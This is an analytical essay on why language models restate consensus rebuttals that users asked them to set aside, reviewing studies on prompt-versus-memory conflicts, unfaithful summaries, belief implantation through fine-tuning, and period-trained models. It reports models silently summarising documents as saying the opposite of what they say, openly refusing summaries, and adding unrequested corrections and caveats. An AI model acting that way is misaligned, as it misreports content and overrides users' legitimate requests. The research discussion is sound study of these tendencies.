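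It is legitimate to ask a model to set aside the consensus rebuttal. A historian may want to know how strong Tycho's case was, and a teacher may want students to find the flaw for themselves. A scientist may want to know what one set of data shows before combining it with the rest. These people should use all the evidence when they decide what to believe in the end, but they aren't asking the model about that.

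The objection is that the same request can be used to produce propaganda. Someone could give a model a list of people who fell ill after a vaccination, tell it to leave out how many people fall ill anyway, and ask what conclusion the list supports.

Some of these requests are illegitimate, but restating the rebuttal is a poor defence against them. If the model adds a correction to the misleading paragraph, the propagandist can delete it. If the model gives only the correction, it has refused the request without saying so, and an open refusal would be more honest. Leaving out a fact also doesn't oblige the model to exaggerate. Without using the omitted figure, it can still say that a list of illnesses, with nothing to compare it to, is weak evidence that the vaccine caused them.

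Stating what evidence supports is different from asserting the conclusion. Philosophers usually hold that asserting something means presenting yourself as believing it, or at least as having grounds for it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a puzzle from G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because the speaker expresses a belief in the first half and denies having it in the second.

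We can use the puzzle to test the parallax reply. "The Earth is at rest, but I don't believe that it is" is absurd in the same way, whereas "These observations favour an Earth at rest, but I don't believe that it is at rest" makes sense. The speaker of the second sentence sincerely asserts only that the observations favour an Earth at rest, and they do, so the reply is honest even without the rebuttal.

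Models seem able to distinguish asserting something from merely saying it, at least when judging other speakers. Zheng and colleagues asked 12 models whether a sentence like Moore's made sense in different situations. In one, a character sincerely asserted it. In another, she read the first half aloud from a worksheet and added the second half as her own comment. The models' acceptance was 53 percentage points higher in the worksheet case when they reasoned first, and 40 points higher when they didn't. For an ordinary sentence, the increases were 6 and 15 points.

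Much of this may be textbook knowledge, since the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues also found that the models' judgements of a speaker did not match what they would say in the speaker's position. A model could therefore understand the distinction and still fail to apply it to its own replies.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, makes the same distinction. Its honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, and answering within a framework that is clear from context doesn't count as lying. The constitution also lists needless caveats among the faults of an overcautious model. An answer about what Tycho's observations support fits these rules easily, because the user has stated the framework outright.

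The objection is that a screenshot of the reply might show only "The observations favour an Earth at rest", which readers could take as the model's view of astronomy. A rebuttal in the next paragraph wouldn't help, because it would be cropped out too. It is safer to put the condition in the sentence itself, as in "Taken alone, these naked-eye observations favour an Earth at rest." This follows the user's instruction and is harder to misquote, although someone could still cut the condition.

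**The user already knows the rebuttal.** Someone who asks a model to leave out the distance of the stars has almost certainly heard of it. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, treat deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a form of lying, but allow an explicit request from the user to override this default. The user in the parallax example has made such a request, and the omission wouldn't change their understanding anyway.

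However, the user may not be the only reader. A teacher might hand the reply to a class, or a company might write the instruction into a chatbot whose customers never see it. We can reasonably expect a user who passes the text on to supply the context, as they would when quoting a book. But this reply fails in the chatbot case, because the customer didn't ask for the omission and may not know what is missing. The third premise is then false, and a short, clear correction may be the right response, especially on a subject such as vaccines.

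The correction has to be clear. A study of 300 people in *Pushback in a Haystack* found that readers may take a reply as neutral or even as agreement when the model objects indirectly or mixes the objection with praise. Among the models' replies to requests for materials, 29% contained both affirmation and objection, usually with the affirmation first. The structure is similar when a reply says the observations favour a resting Earth and then mentions the distance of the stars in passing. Such a reply disobeys a user who knows the rebuttal, and might still not inform a reader who doesn't.

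## Whether the habit comes from pretraining or later training

The phrase "training-data prior" implies that the habit comes from pretraining. On this explanation, a model mentions the distance of the stars because so many pages about the missing parallax do. A competing explanation is that the habit comes from post-training. Developers reward assistants for being truthful and careful, and a model rewarded for correcting users may keep correcting one who has told it not to.

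Under both accounts, the content of the rebuttal has to come from pretraining, because post-training examples are unlikely to contain much about Friedrich Bessel. The accounts differ on why the model brings up the rebuttal after the user has excluded it.

### What each account predicts

A base model has had only pretraining. If the habit comes from pretraining, base models should restate the rebuttal at least as often as the assistants built from them. If it comes from later training, the assistants should do it more often.

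The accounts also make different predictions about rebuttals that rest only on convention. Suppose a user describes a tasting at which most guests preferred red wine with their salmon, and asks what this suggests, leaving aside the usual advice that red wine overpowers fish. The advice is common, but developers have little reason to reward a model for defending it. If the habit comes from pretraining, models should restate this advice as often as an equally common scientific rebuttal, whereas if it comes from later training, they should restate it less often.

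The first comparison, between base models and assistants, is hard to run fairly because a base model may treat "leave out the distance of the stars" as text to continue, not as an instruction. Even if assistants restated rebuttals less often than base models, post-training could still have taught them to correct people, with that effect hidden by a larger one from training in following instructions. The evidence so far comes from simpler conflicts between a prompt and stored knowledge.

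### Base models and assistants given a false statement

Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, gave models a false statement such as "The capital of France is London" and then asked, as separate yes-or-no questions, whether Paris is the capital and whether London is. They used only facts that the model got right without the false statement. Answering no and then yes counted as following the prompt, and answering yes and then no counted as relying on memory. The score is the number of prompt-following answers divided by the total of both kinds.

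The paper tested the base and assistant versions of nine models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, 18 models in all, with 1 to 30 billion parameters. At least two of the nine pairs gave too few usable answers and were dropped, leaving at most seven. In most of the remaining pairs, the base version followed the false statement more often. The paper shows the sizes of these differences in charts and gives a number only for an exception, Qwen3-8B, whose assistant version followed the prompt 10.6% more than its base version.

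Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the prompt less than smaller ones, though again with no stated figure. The Qwen3 assistants followed it often at every size. The Llama and Gemma trend fits the pretraining explanation at least as well as the later-training one, since a larger model can store more from pretraining.

The difference between base and assistant versions somewhat supports the post-training account, but the researchers filtered the facts separately for each model, so the two versions of a model may have answered different questions. The assistants were also right to reject the statement, because it came with no evidence and nobody had asked them to reason from it.

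*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared base and assistant models in three families. In all three, the assistant models followed the prompt less often than the base models when it stated a false fact tersely. When a coherent passage offered evidence for the false fact, the difference nearly disappeared, and both kinds of model followed the passage 88–100% of the time. Post-training seems to have made these models warier of bare assertions without making them ignore evidence. This is encouraging for the parallax user, because that user supplies observations.

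### Summaries of documents the model disagrees with

The documents in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* also present evidence, but models handled many of them worse. The study uses 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words, written as reports of large research projects. The documents in each pair differ only in their main claim, which the model should accept in one and reject in the other. The model has to summarise each document in a sentence. It fails if it corrects the claim, much as a model fails when it restates a rebuttal it was told to set aside.

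A second model sorted the summaries into eight categories.

| What the model does | Counted as |
|---|---|
| Reports the claim as written | Faithful |
| Reports the claim and adds a clearly separate disclaimer | Faithful |
| Weakens the claim, so that "confirmed" becomes "claims" | Unfaithful |
| Inserts a verdict such as "falsely" | Unfaithful |
| Reports the claim, then corrects it | Unfaithful |
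| Treats the document as fiction, satire or a thought experiment | Unfaithful |
| Refuses to summarise | Unfaithful |
| Reports the opposite claim without saying so | Unfaithful |

The parallax user would count the separate disclaimer as a failure too.

The main measure is the percentage of faithful summaries when the model should accept the claim, minus the percentage when it should reject it. This gap was positive for all 22 model versions, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, as it was faithful to 99.0% of the documents with claims it should accept and 66.7% of the others. Model size also mattered, with a gap of 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.1 for the 70B version.

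### The gap at each stage of post-training

For four open models, the researchers could measure the gap after successive stages of training. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The last is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

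| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled during DPO in all four models. The unfaithful summaries also became harder to spot. On documents that made false health or science claims or expressed social stereotypes, the share of Tulu 3 70B's summaries that were faithful fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, while the share that silently reported the opposite claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. The share that visibly hedged rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

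This is the best evidence that later training strengthens the tendency to override a prompt. It doesn't show where the tendency starts, because the table has no column for base models. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* attributes the gap after supervised fine-tuning to the fine-tuning itself, but some of it could have come from pretraining.

The study's only test of a base model used OLMo 3 7B. The researchers took faithful and unfaithful summaries written by the final version and measured which kind each earlier version assigned higher probability, given the document. Every version assigned higher probability to the faithful ones overall. This preference was stronger in the base model than in the final version on the health, science and stereotype documents, but weaker on factual and mathematical claims and on matters of opinion. Post-training therefore left this model's preference for faithful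 summaries weaker only on sensitive subjects. The test is indirect, since the base model might never have written the sentences it was scoring.

### Astronomy, stereotypes and opinion

One category, made up of 52 harmless false factual claims such as "The Sun orbits around the Earth", is very close to the parallax case. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet each reported 73.1% of these claims faithfully. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final version, Tulu 3 8B's rate fell from 94.2% to 67.3%, as expected if the habit comes from post-training, but OLMo 3 7B's rose from 84.6% to 86.5%, a difference of one summary.

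Across all the models, the gap averaged 30.7 points on the sensitive documents, 16.8 on factual and mathematical ones and −0.4 on disputed historical, political and scientific questions. The last figure does little to show whether the habit comes from pretraining or later training, because either explanation would lead us to expect a small gap there. When no view dominates the training text, the model has no strong prior, and there is also little that developers would reward it for correcting.

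Claude Sonnet's results suggest that "truthfulness" doesn't fully describe what post-training teaches. The model faithfully summarised 87.5% of the documents with false health or science claims but only 25.2% of those with stereotypes, many of which it openly refused to summarise. A model trained mainly to correct falsehoods should have had at least as much trouble with the false health and science claims, so training to avoid offence explains the pattern better. However, developers have good reason to train models to avoid stereotypes, so these results can't stand in for a test of the red wine example, and conventional advice that harms nobody remains untested.

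To test the role of safety training directly, the researchers also post-trained Llama 3.1 8B with and without the examples that a classifier had marked as safety-related. Without these examples, the final gap shrank only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Faithfulness rose by 7.5 points on the sensitive documents and fell slightly on the factual and mathematical ones. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* calls safety training a primary driver on sensitive subjects and attributes the factual overrides mainly to the model's knowledge. The second conclusion would support the explanation based on training-data priors for a subject like astronomy, but the experiment can't establish it, because the remaining post-training data could also have trained the model to make corrections.

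There is some sign that later training contributes to the habit. Researchers tested the reward model released with Tulu 3, a program that scores answers for use in training, on faithful and unfaithful responses built from fixed templates. It scored the faithful response higher in 97.4% of pairs on matters of opinion and 78.6% on sensitive subjects. On harmless factual falsehoods, it usually scored the unfaithful response higher. A model trained on such scores could learn to correct a factual error even when the task is to report what a document claims.

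Another part of the study tested an instruction closer to the parallax user's. It told models to report only what the document stated and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement. Faithfulness to the disagreeable documents rose from 78.6% to 96.1% for GPT-4o and from 66.7% to 75.5% for Claude Sonnet, but fell from 73.2% to 68.0% for Tulu 3 8B. Without the instruction, Gemma 3 12B had often reported a stereotype and added a separate disclaimer. The instruction ended the disclaimers, but the model did not give the plain report more often, and its faithfulness to those documents fell from 86.9% to 60.6%.

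### Warnings that fine-tuning does not teach

The prior account depends on the assumption that a model trained on many debunkings will learn to debunk. An experiment published in 2026 complicates this. Researchers invented six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They generated documents that presented each claim as true, then added warnings that the story was fabricated before and after the text.

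Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B's answers agreed with the claims 2.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on the documents with warnings, they agreed 88.6% of the time, almost as often as after fine-tuning on the same documents without warnings (92.4%). The researchers call this effect negation neglect. Repeating the warning around every sentence that mentioned the claim didn't prevent it. When the researchers put the documents with warnings in the prompt instead, the model's answers agreed with the claims only 15.3% of the time, so the model could interpret the warnings.

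Models usually debunk myths, and in the parallax case the debunking is the problem. But if a warning has so little effect in training, models should have learned many debunked myths as true.

The wording of real debunkings probably explains much of this, because an ordinary article about a myth tends to both deny the claim directly and state what really happened. When the documents put the denial in the sentence itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", agreement with the claim was 0% and 7% for the two claims tested. When the warnings also included what had really happened, such as who won the race, agreement averaged 39.9% across the six claims.

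The balance between text that supports a claim and text that contradicts it may also matter. Pretraining data about a famous myth includes a lot of text that simply describes the facts, whereas each fine-tuned model was trained on many documents about one made-up claim. One of the researchers recalled an unpublished test in which half the documents asserted a claim and half denied it within the sentence. The models' agreement with the more outlandish claims ended up near zero.

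A third possibility is that models learn to take warnings into account from the much more varied text in pretraining, but not from narrow fine-tuning. This is plausible, but a small attempt to teach it with more varied documents had mixed or negative results. In another experiment, extra examples kept a model denying a claim while it trained on the documents with warnings. This model predicted the documents as well as one that had come to assert the claim, but when training continued without the extra examples, its agreement with the claim quickly rose again.

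Finally, a model might learn both the myth and its debunking in pretraining, then learn in post-training to give the debunking. In some informal tests, models repeated the conclusions of retracted scientific papers when asked about the subject, but when asked about the paper itself, they said it had been retracted. One model can therefore contain both versions, though nobody has shown that post-training is usually why it gives the debunking.

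Of these answers, wording has the most direct support, though that support comes from only two claims. It also fits the parallax case, where the rebuttal goes well beyond labeling a claim false and includes ordinary statements such as "The stars are too far away" and "Bessel measured the shift in 1838". A model could learn these statements from repetition even if it handles labels badly. Negation neglect is therefore a poor objection to the prior account here, although it does show that counting the texts that call a claim false is a bad way to estimate a model's prior.

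### Training the habit down

Changing the preference data in DPO can also limit how much the gap grows. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, the researchers reran DPO on the pre-DPO version of Tulu 3 8B, after changing the pairs so that the faithful summary of a disagreeable document was the preferred answer. The gap grew from 6.3 points before DPO to 10.7, instead of the 21.6 it reached with the original pairs.

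Related work from February 2026 reported that training on pure deduction made models follow stated premises over their knowledge of the world. Models failed to do this when Yamin and colleagues asked them to assume that rain makes deserts expand. Deduction may suit this training especially well because a valid argument stays valid when its premises are false. But it may not help with the parallax question, because a model could learn to accept any premise it is given and still add facts that the premises leave out.

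These results suggest that developers could reduce restatement. They are weaker evidence about where it comes from, because later training can suppress a tendency whether it began in pretraining or afterward.

### How far the two sources can be separated

Current evidence suggests that, on sensitive subjects, pretraining supplies the facts and later training, especially DPO, makes models more likely to use them to contradict a document. The evidence is much less clear for harmless science. Tulu 3 8B became worse at reporting false factual claims during post-training, but OLMo 3 7B didn't, and removing the safety examples left most of the overall gap. Nobody has measured how often a base model restates a rebuttal it was told to leave out, so calling the cause a "training-data prior" is still partly a guess.

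Open models with published checkpoints would allow a better test. An experimenter could give each checkpoint of one model, starting with the base model, the same few worked examples in which the answer leaves out an excluded objection. The examples would help the base model follow the format. The questions would pair scientific rebuttals with conventional ones that are about as common in the training text. If the base model restated both kinds as often as the final assistant did, post-training would be an unlikely cause. If restatement appeared mainly after DPO, and mainly for scientific rebuttals, the training-data prior alone would not explain it.

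A mixed result is quite likely, and even a clear one would not isolate the prior's effect, because every version of the model would have been pretrained on text containing the rebuttal. Isolating that effect requires a model pretrained without the rebuttal.

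## Models trained on text that lacks the rebuttal

If a model's training text never mentions the rebuttal that the stars are too distant to show a visible shift, the model can't repeat it from memory. The model could still work it out, as Copernicus did. But if models restate the rebuttal because of a training-data prior, a model pretrained without it should raise it far less often.

Several groups now train period models, which learn only from text written before a chosen year. The main ones have cutoffs of 1900, 1913 and 1930, so they suit rebuttals that came later but not the parallax question, whose rebuttal is older. For example, the training text of a model with a 1930 cutoff shouldn't include plate tectonics, now the standard reply to old arguments that the continents have never moved. But it will include the consensus of that time, when most geologists objected that no known force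 could move a continent. The model might restate that objection in place of the modern rebuttal.

### How to build a period model

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of that text came from Harvard Library's scanned books. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931, including newspapers, patents and case law.

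Modern text can slip into such a corpus in several ways:

- A later edition of an old book may contain a modern introduction or footnotes, and a scan may include library stamps.
- A catalogue may date every volume of a journal to the year the journal began. TypewriterLM learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 this way.
- The software that turns page images into text may add to it. Modern systems make fewer mistakes than older ones, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes insert modern facts.
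- Post-training usually relies on questions and answers written by modern people or models.

Footnotes are especially risky because they are a likely place for an editor to rebut an outdated argument. Developers filter out these footnotes with keyword rules or with classifiers that detect anachronistic phrases.

For post-training, Luo and colleagues accepted only answers whose words all came from a historical source passage or a short list of function words such as "the". Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but later used Claude models to score Talkie's answers and hold conversations with it. They acknowledge that this influenced its behaviour in anachronistic ways, and an earlier version wrote in listicles after reinforcement learning.

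To check a cutoff, researchers measure how surprising a model finds descriptions of dated events:

surprise = −log<sub>2</sub> *p*(description) / length of the description in bytes.

Surprise rises around the cutoff in TypewriterLM and Talkie but stays flat in a modern Llama model. But a rise doesn't prove that a model's training text stopped at the cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff whose surprise began to rise before then, partly because the court chronicles in its corpus ended in 1820. Other models trained on older text also showed a rise, whether or not that text stopped in 1840.

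Luo and colleagues also asked period models to explain events and date them. One version of TypewriterLM got only 6.2% of the events before its cutoff right, so its 0.1% score on later events is weak evidence that its corpus contains no later text. By the same strict standard, Talkie got 34.5% of the earlier events right and none of the later ones, but Levine and colleagues report that it contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, which both came after its cutoff. Before using a period model to study restatement, an experimenter would therefore have to search its corpus for the particular rebuttal.

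### A model that read only geocentric astronomy

*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (De Bernardis, 2026) tested whether a model trained only on geocentric astronomy from before Copernicus would ever write that the Earth moves.

Too little premodern text was available to teach a model English, so De Bernardis started with 2,851 general works, some fairly recent, from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. He left out books catalogued under astronomy or science and used a keyword filter to remove passages about Copernicus, Galileo or the Earth's orbit. He trained Model A, which has 110 million parameters, on this text. He then fine-tuned it on English translations of pre-Copernican astronomy, with translators' notes filtered out, to produce Model B.

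That second corpus included Aristotle's *On the Heavens*, which contains an early version of the argument from missing parallax. Unless the filter removed the passage, Model B was trained on the argument without the modern rebuttal. That makes it the closest match to the model this test requires, but the experiment included no questions about parallax.

In the study, both models continued 112 unfinished sentences written in an old-fashioned style, 15 times each. A quarter of the sentences were about astronomical observations, such as "Concerning the seeming retrogression of the planets, it must be said that". The others were general openings, statements and questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 then labelled the continuations.

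| Share of continuations that | Model A (general text) | Model B (plus old astronomy) |
|---|---|---|
| Mention the Earth moving | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Clearly assert that it moves | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Favour an Earth at the centre or at rest | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Discuss astronomy without a clear position | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Training on geocentric astronomy made the model's output vaguer but not more geocentric. The model more often used phrases such as "it would seem", which are common in medieval scholarship.

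Model B once generated the statement that "the whole earth moves on its axis, and revolves naturally about one center". De Bernardis suggests that the model produces such sentences by recombining learned patterns, and doesn't claim that it reasoned its way to them. A simpler explanation is that some modern astronomy got past the filter. Model A was trained on no astronomy books, yet it mentioned the Earth's motion more often than Model B did, and it could have picked this up from a passing remark in a novel. About 94% of the output was only partly coherent, so we can't use these models to learn what a competent reader of Ptolemy would infer.

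### The same astronomy added to a modern model

In the second phase, De Bernardis fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the same astronomy texts with QLoRA, which saves computing resources by keeping the original parameters fixed and training a small set of added ones. The model received the same prompts and generated five continuations of each. Claude now labelled the style of explanation separately from the position taken. It counted celestial spheres and epicycles as premodern, and planets orbiting the Sun as modern.

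| | Original Qwen | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geocentric | 8.2% | 14.6% | 15.9% |
| Heliocentric | 21.4% | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| Premodern style | 30.9% | 64.5% | 65.4% |
| Geocentric, among premodern explanations | 24.3% | 22.7% | 23.5% |
| Heliocentric, among premodern explanations | 12.7% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Heliocentric, among modern explanations | 68.7% | 71.0% | 66.7% |

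(The paper gives the original model's premodern share as 35.2% in another place.)

Almost no geocentric answers came in any other style, so

P(geocentric) ≈ P(premodern) × P(geocentric | premodern).

The product is 7.5% (0.309 × 0.243) for the original model and 15.4% (0.654 × 0.235) after 1,000 steps, and only the first factor changed much. De Bernardis concludes that fine-tuning mostly made the model explain things in a premodern way more often, and left its conclusions within each style largely unchanged.

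This is right for geocentric answers but not for heliocentric ones, which fell from 12.7% to 2.2% of premodern explanations. The two labels also overlap, since spheres and epicycles belong to geocentric astronomy. Stricter definitions gave the same pattern, with about a third of premodern explanations geocentric both before and after fine-tuning.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to restatement. When the fine-tuned model explained something in modern terms, the explanation was heliocentric about two thirds of the time, the same as before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made modern astronomy less likely to come up but didn't remove it, so a fine-tuned model can't substitute for one that never read the rebuttal.

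The experiment also suggests that a prompt's wording affects how often a model gives a geocentric answer. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen continued 13% of the astronomy prompts geocentrically but answered only 5% of the questions that way. A parallax question phrased as an unfinished sixteenth-century sentence might draw fewer modern objections than a direct question, but De Bernardis gave the models no observations to reason from and did not tell them to set anything aside.

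### What GPT-1900 and Talkie had to infer

GPT-1900, which has 3.29 billion parameters, comes closer to a test of inference. Its developer used reinforcement learning to train it to work out why nineteenth-century physics can't explain observations such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. The model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, reports a physics score of 0.58 and better results from a later version.

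The score is hard to interpret because the card doesn't explain the scale or give the model's score before this training. We also can't be sure that the model had learned no later physics. According to the card for a cleaner version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model was trained on some text from after 1900. The version that scored 0.58 appears to descend from that base model. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-1900's instruction tuning also used answers freely written by modern models. The model could have learned something from the reward too, since it favoured good explanations of these same problems.

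Levine and colleagues recall Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. They don't report such a test for Talkie, but they did test whether period models could learn Python, a programming language from the 1990s, from a few example functions. Given 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved far fewer problems than models with the same architecture trained on the web, though they slowly improved with size. Every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, a model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

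No consensus interfered with induction here, and the models were still poor at it. Text about programming gives modern models a helpful prior, so removing a prior can make induction better or worse.

### Period-trained, fine-tuned and prompted models

A user who wants an answer from the past can use a model trained only on text from the period, a modern model fine-tuned on old text, or a modern model told to answer as if it were an earlier date. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches on 866 questions drawn from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question specifies a context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897. Some questions ask for missing phrases or sentences, some for a passage or line of dialogue that fits the context, and others for facts or textbook inferences. A few test whether the model declines to give information that nobody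 had at the time.

One way to score a model is to check whether it assigns the real historical answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Talkie did best, answering 39.5% of the missing-text questions correctly, compared with 18.2% for a web-trained version. Fine-tuning on period text raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 8.6% to 36.2%, but its score on facts and inferences fell from 37.0% to 34.4%. Much of the gain may come from style, because modern models assign low probability to old-fashioned sentences even when the content is right.

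The order reversed when the models wrote their own answers.

| Model | Missing text | Passages and dialogue | Facts and inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, instruction-tuned | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period text | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, prompted | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Fine-tuning helped GPT-4.1 write passages that suited the period but lowered its other scores. GPT-6 Astra, with only a prompt, did far better than either version of GPT-4.1. Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that reason about how the past differed from the present, rather than from models kept ignorant of the present.

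That is encouraging for the parallax user, who also has to rely on a prompt. But sounding like a writer from 1884 is easier than drawing a conclusion that modern astronomy rejects. The benchmark's inference questions come mostly from old textbooks and cover subjects such as arithmetic, grammar and engineering, where the right answer is usually the same today.

### Ignorant and also weaker

The comparison is confounded because period models, besides lacking the modern rebuttal, are much less capable than modern models. On a set of easy school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 43.3% and Talkie 55.8%, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model with less than a third of Talkie's parameters, scored 77.4%.

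Some of this gap comes from the wording of the tests. Luo and colleagues took everyday scenes from another benchmark and rewrote them in older English. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, which cut the gap from 30 points to 14. The quality of the training text also matters. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

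Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that no available model differs from a period model only in its training cutoff. Talkie's web-trained twin comes closest, with the same architecture and amount of compute, but its training text is cleaner and covers different subjects.

A period model may be free of the modern consensus and still too weak to infer a new theory, so its failure doesn't rule out the prior as the cause when a modern model fails. Success would be more informative, because a lack of capability couldn't explain why a weak period model drew the right conclusion from the evidence while a stronger modern one restated the rebuttal.

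Even then, the experimenter would have to check that the conclusion came from the evidence. A model trained on geocentric astronomy might just repeat the claim from its training text that the Earth is at rest. If the conclusion did come from the evidence, adding the observations to the prompt should at least increase the model's confidence in it.

A better experiment would train two models of the same size, one on a full modern corpus and the other on the same corpus with only the passages that contain one rebuttal deleted. The training text would be equally clean and the models would have nearly the same general knowledge, which would remove most of the confound. The experiment would be expensive with large models, and a capable model could reconstruct the rebuttal from related facts.

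### Whether a consensus prior prevents discovery

If a strong prior can stop a model from stating what old observations support, it might also stop a model from accepting a new observation that contradicts current science. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make this argument about the natural sciences in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They reason that models trained on published papers learn a field's consensus as their prior, that the most important discoveries contradict that consensus, and that models are therefore unlikely to propose them.

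Bisht and colleagues think, for example, that a statistical model would probably have discarded Dan Shechtman's 1982 observation of a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry. Periodic crystals provably can't produce such a pattern, and other scientists were hostile to the finding for years. But Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist, had found quasicrystals, which are ordered without being periodic, and he later won a Nobel Prize.

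The case resembles the missing parallax. The theorem was correct, as the geometry of parallax is, so either the observation was misleading or the crystal wasn't periodic. Most scientists had dismissed the second possibility.

The first premise is broadly right but incomplete, because models also learn minority and obsolete views, as Qwen's geocentric answers show. The second is true of only some discoveries. Bessel's measurement of stellar parallax was a major discovery, but it confirmed what astronomers already believed.

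The conclusion has two further problems. First, the relevant probability is that of a hypothesis given the evidence the model has seen, and Shechtman's pattern makes quasicrystals much more plausible. Second, an improbable output can still appear if the model tries often enough. A hypothesis with a 1-in-1,000 chance on each independent attempt will turn up at least once in 3,000 attempts about 95% of the time. Somebody then has to recognise the hypothesis among the other outputs. A proof assistant can check a mathematical proof in seconds, while an attempt to synthesise a new material can take months. Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics from their argument for this reason.

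Models might also propose too narrow a range of ideas. Bisht and colleagues found that 12 frontier models from four providers generated similar hypotheses in two fields. They attribute this partly to post-training, which rewards answers that people find familiar. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), which is based on ratings by 6,749 scientists, reports the same narrowness in chat models but a wider range of ideas in reasoning models. None of the models proposed that an effect was absent without being prompted, which scientists do more readily.

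*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small test of an open 20-billion-parameter model that included Shechtman's case. The model had to decide which of two explanations reinterpreted the existing theory: quasicrystals, or the chemist Linus Pauling's proposal that ordinary crystals had grown together. It was right in all 12 trials when the prompt used the real names, but only half the time, no better than chance, when the names were disguised. Over all five cases, accuracy fell from 87% to 48%. This suggests that the model had memorised famous discoveries but could not recognise one. However, accuracy also fell, from 83% to 25%, on the two cases that were invented. Those had no history to memorise, so meaningful names must have helped in some other way.

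### A new claim and a claim that contradicts the consensus

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how often a model will produce true statements that it never saw in training. The account starts with the monofact rate *m*, the number of statements that occur exactly once in the training data divided by the number of documents. If many statements occur only once, the training data probably lacks many other true ones.

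Among the unseen statements, some form a frontier of plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true given the training data. Let ρ be the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside this frontier. For a well-calibrated model and a large training set, the expected share of its output that consists of discoveries is

at least α(1 − ρ)*m* and at most β*m*.

If *m* is 0.2, α is 0.1, and β and ρ are both 0.5, discoveries would make up between 1% and 10% of the output. The same α and β imply between one and nine false candidates for every true one.

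The researchers tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, with the monofact rate set in advance. The correct answers came from data published after the models' cutoffs. Higher monofact rates consistently led to more discoveries. This suggests that models discover less when their training corpus keeps repeating the same statements, which partly supports Bisht and colleagues.

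But the theorem assumes that every statement in the training data is true. True statements can't contradict each other, so the discoveries it covers are new claims that are consistent with the existing ones. If a corpus contains the claim that the Earth is at rest, the theorem doesn't apply to a model's chances of discovering that the Earth moves.

A similar limit applies to the mathematical results of 2026. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention two to which frontier models contributed. One is a construction in which a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, breaks down in finite time. The other is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about when other polynomials can reverse a system of polynomials. These results are strong evidence that models can do more than repeat what they have read. The counterexample even contradicts a statement that must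 appear many times in the training text.

But that text also calls the statement a conjecture. Mathematicians had no proof of it and no standard rebuttal to anyone who doubted it. Unlike Shechtman's finding, neither mathematical result contradicted something its field considered settled.

The parallax question differs from all of these cases because it doesn't require a new idea. "The Earth is at rest" is an ancient claim that appears many times in every large model's training data. Even if a consensus prior does prevent discovery, a lack of training data doesn't explain why a model restates the rebuttal instead of producing the alternative.

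### Agents that ignore their results

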